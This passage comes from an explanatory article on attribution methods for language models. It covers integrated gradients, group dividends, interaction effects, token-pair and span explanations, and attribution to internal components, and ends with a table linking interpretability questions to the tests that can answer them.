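It then takes absolute values and rescales them to add up to 1 over all groups. Each group's result is its "dividend", which is meant to measure what the group contributes as a unit. The value of a phrase is the sum of its own dividend and those of all the smaller groups inside it, down to the single coordinates of each embedding.

In one example, a classifier based on the language model XLNet labels "Frenetic but not really funny." as negative. "Frenetic but" has a value of 0.407 and "not really funny" has 0.454. The three words of the second phrase have values of 0.165, 0.099 and 0.189, which add up to 0.453, so the phrase as a unit adds almost nothing to the values of its words.

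The formula makes this likely. The dot product adds up the ordinary scores of the group's members, so

IDG(S) = (sum of the integrated-gradients scores in S)/‖z‖

A group's dividend therefore contains no information about interactions beyond what is already in the ordinary scores. The product model, the capped-sum model and the purely additive model (x1 + x2)/2 all have ordinary scores of (1/2, 1/2). In all three, each word gets a dividend of 0.29 and the pair gets 0.41, although the words in the additive model don't interact. With real embeddings, the hundreds of coordinate dividends also far outweigh the one for the phrase. Sikdar and colleagues' method gives each phrase a readable score, but you can't tell from that score whether "not" reversed the meaning of "funny" or only added to it, although they say the method captures negation.

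To measure an interaction, we have to compare the effect of one word with and without the other. With the rest of the text fixed, this takes four runs:

interaction = F(both) − F(without word 1) − F(without word 2) + F(without either)

This equals the sum of the two leave-one-out scores minus the total change in output, which an earlier section used to tell the toy models apart. For "not good" it is −2 − 0 − 2 + 0 = −4, so the output is 4 lower than the words' separate effects would predict.

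Scores for single tokens don't show which tokens the model matched with each other. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of a fact-checking model that compares a claim with a piece of evidence. Single-token scores might highlight "Rodney", "California" and "USA" without showing that the model matched "Rodney" in the claim with "Rodney" in the evidence. A score for the pair can show that link, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 190 in a text of 20 tokens to 124,750 in one of 500. Sun therefore distinguishes explanations that score pairs of tokens from those that score pairs of spans, which are longer stretches of text. Scoring spans leaves few enough pairs for a person to read.

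Pairs still miss effects that need three or more words, and the spans have to be chosen well. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead builds networks that learn groups of features during training and predict from them. The paper proves that one score per feature can fail on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, where scores for groups can succeed. This approach, like the diffusion model trained with masks, only helps people who can train the model themselves.

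### Which steps led to the answer?

Integrated gradients can't show how a network computes its answer, because it gives the same scores to any two networks whose outputs match on every input (a property called implementation invariance). We couldn't tell from high scores for "3" and "4" in "3 × 4 =" whether the network looked up a stored result or added 4 three times.

Researchers can apply the same formula to a network's internal parts instead of its input tokens. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares methods for ranking attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs, which process each token separately. It rates a method higher when the top-ranked parts preserve more of the model's performance.

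| Tasks | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | The paper's learned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, four versions | 1.10 to 1.26 | 1.10 to 1.27 | 1.12 to 1.65 |
| Arithmetic, four versions | 0.14 | 0.91 to 1.20 | 1.26 to 1.89 |

All three methods used about 2,000 backward passes. Integrating the gradients made almost no difference for grammar but greatly improved the results for arithmetic, where gradient times input failed. The learned method did better still. These results are more favourable to integrated gradients than most of the recent tests on input tokens, so its weakness on input tokens may come partly from the baselines and paths that text requires.

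A ranking of internal parts still doesn't show what each part does. To find out what an attention head does, researchers have to change its activity, for example by inserting the values it had on another prompt, and see whether the answer changes as their explanation predicts.

### Scores as a guide to interventions

Some questions need only the scores, while others need a run of the model on a changed input or with changed internal values.

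| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| How does the change in output from this baseline divide among the tokens? | Integrated gradients, for the chosen path |
| Would the output change if this token were masked? | One extra run, or an exact sequential score |
| Would it change if the word were a different one? | A run with that word |
| Do two words depend on each other? | The four runs of the interaction formula |
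| Does the model rely on this cue in general? | Runs on many texts with and without the cue |
| Which internal steps produce the answer? | Changes to the model's internal values |
| Is the word good evidence for the answer? | Data about the world, not only the model |

For most of these questions, the scores help us decide what to test first. In the 2017 question classifier, "charles" had a high score for yes/no answers. To test whether the classifier uses the name as a cue, we could replace "charles" with other names, add it to questions that ask for a date or a number, and count how often the predicted answer type changes.
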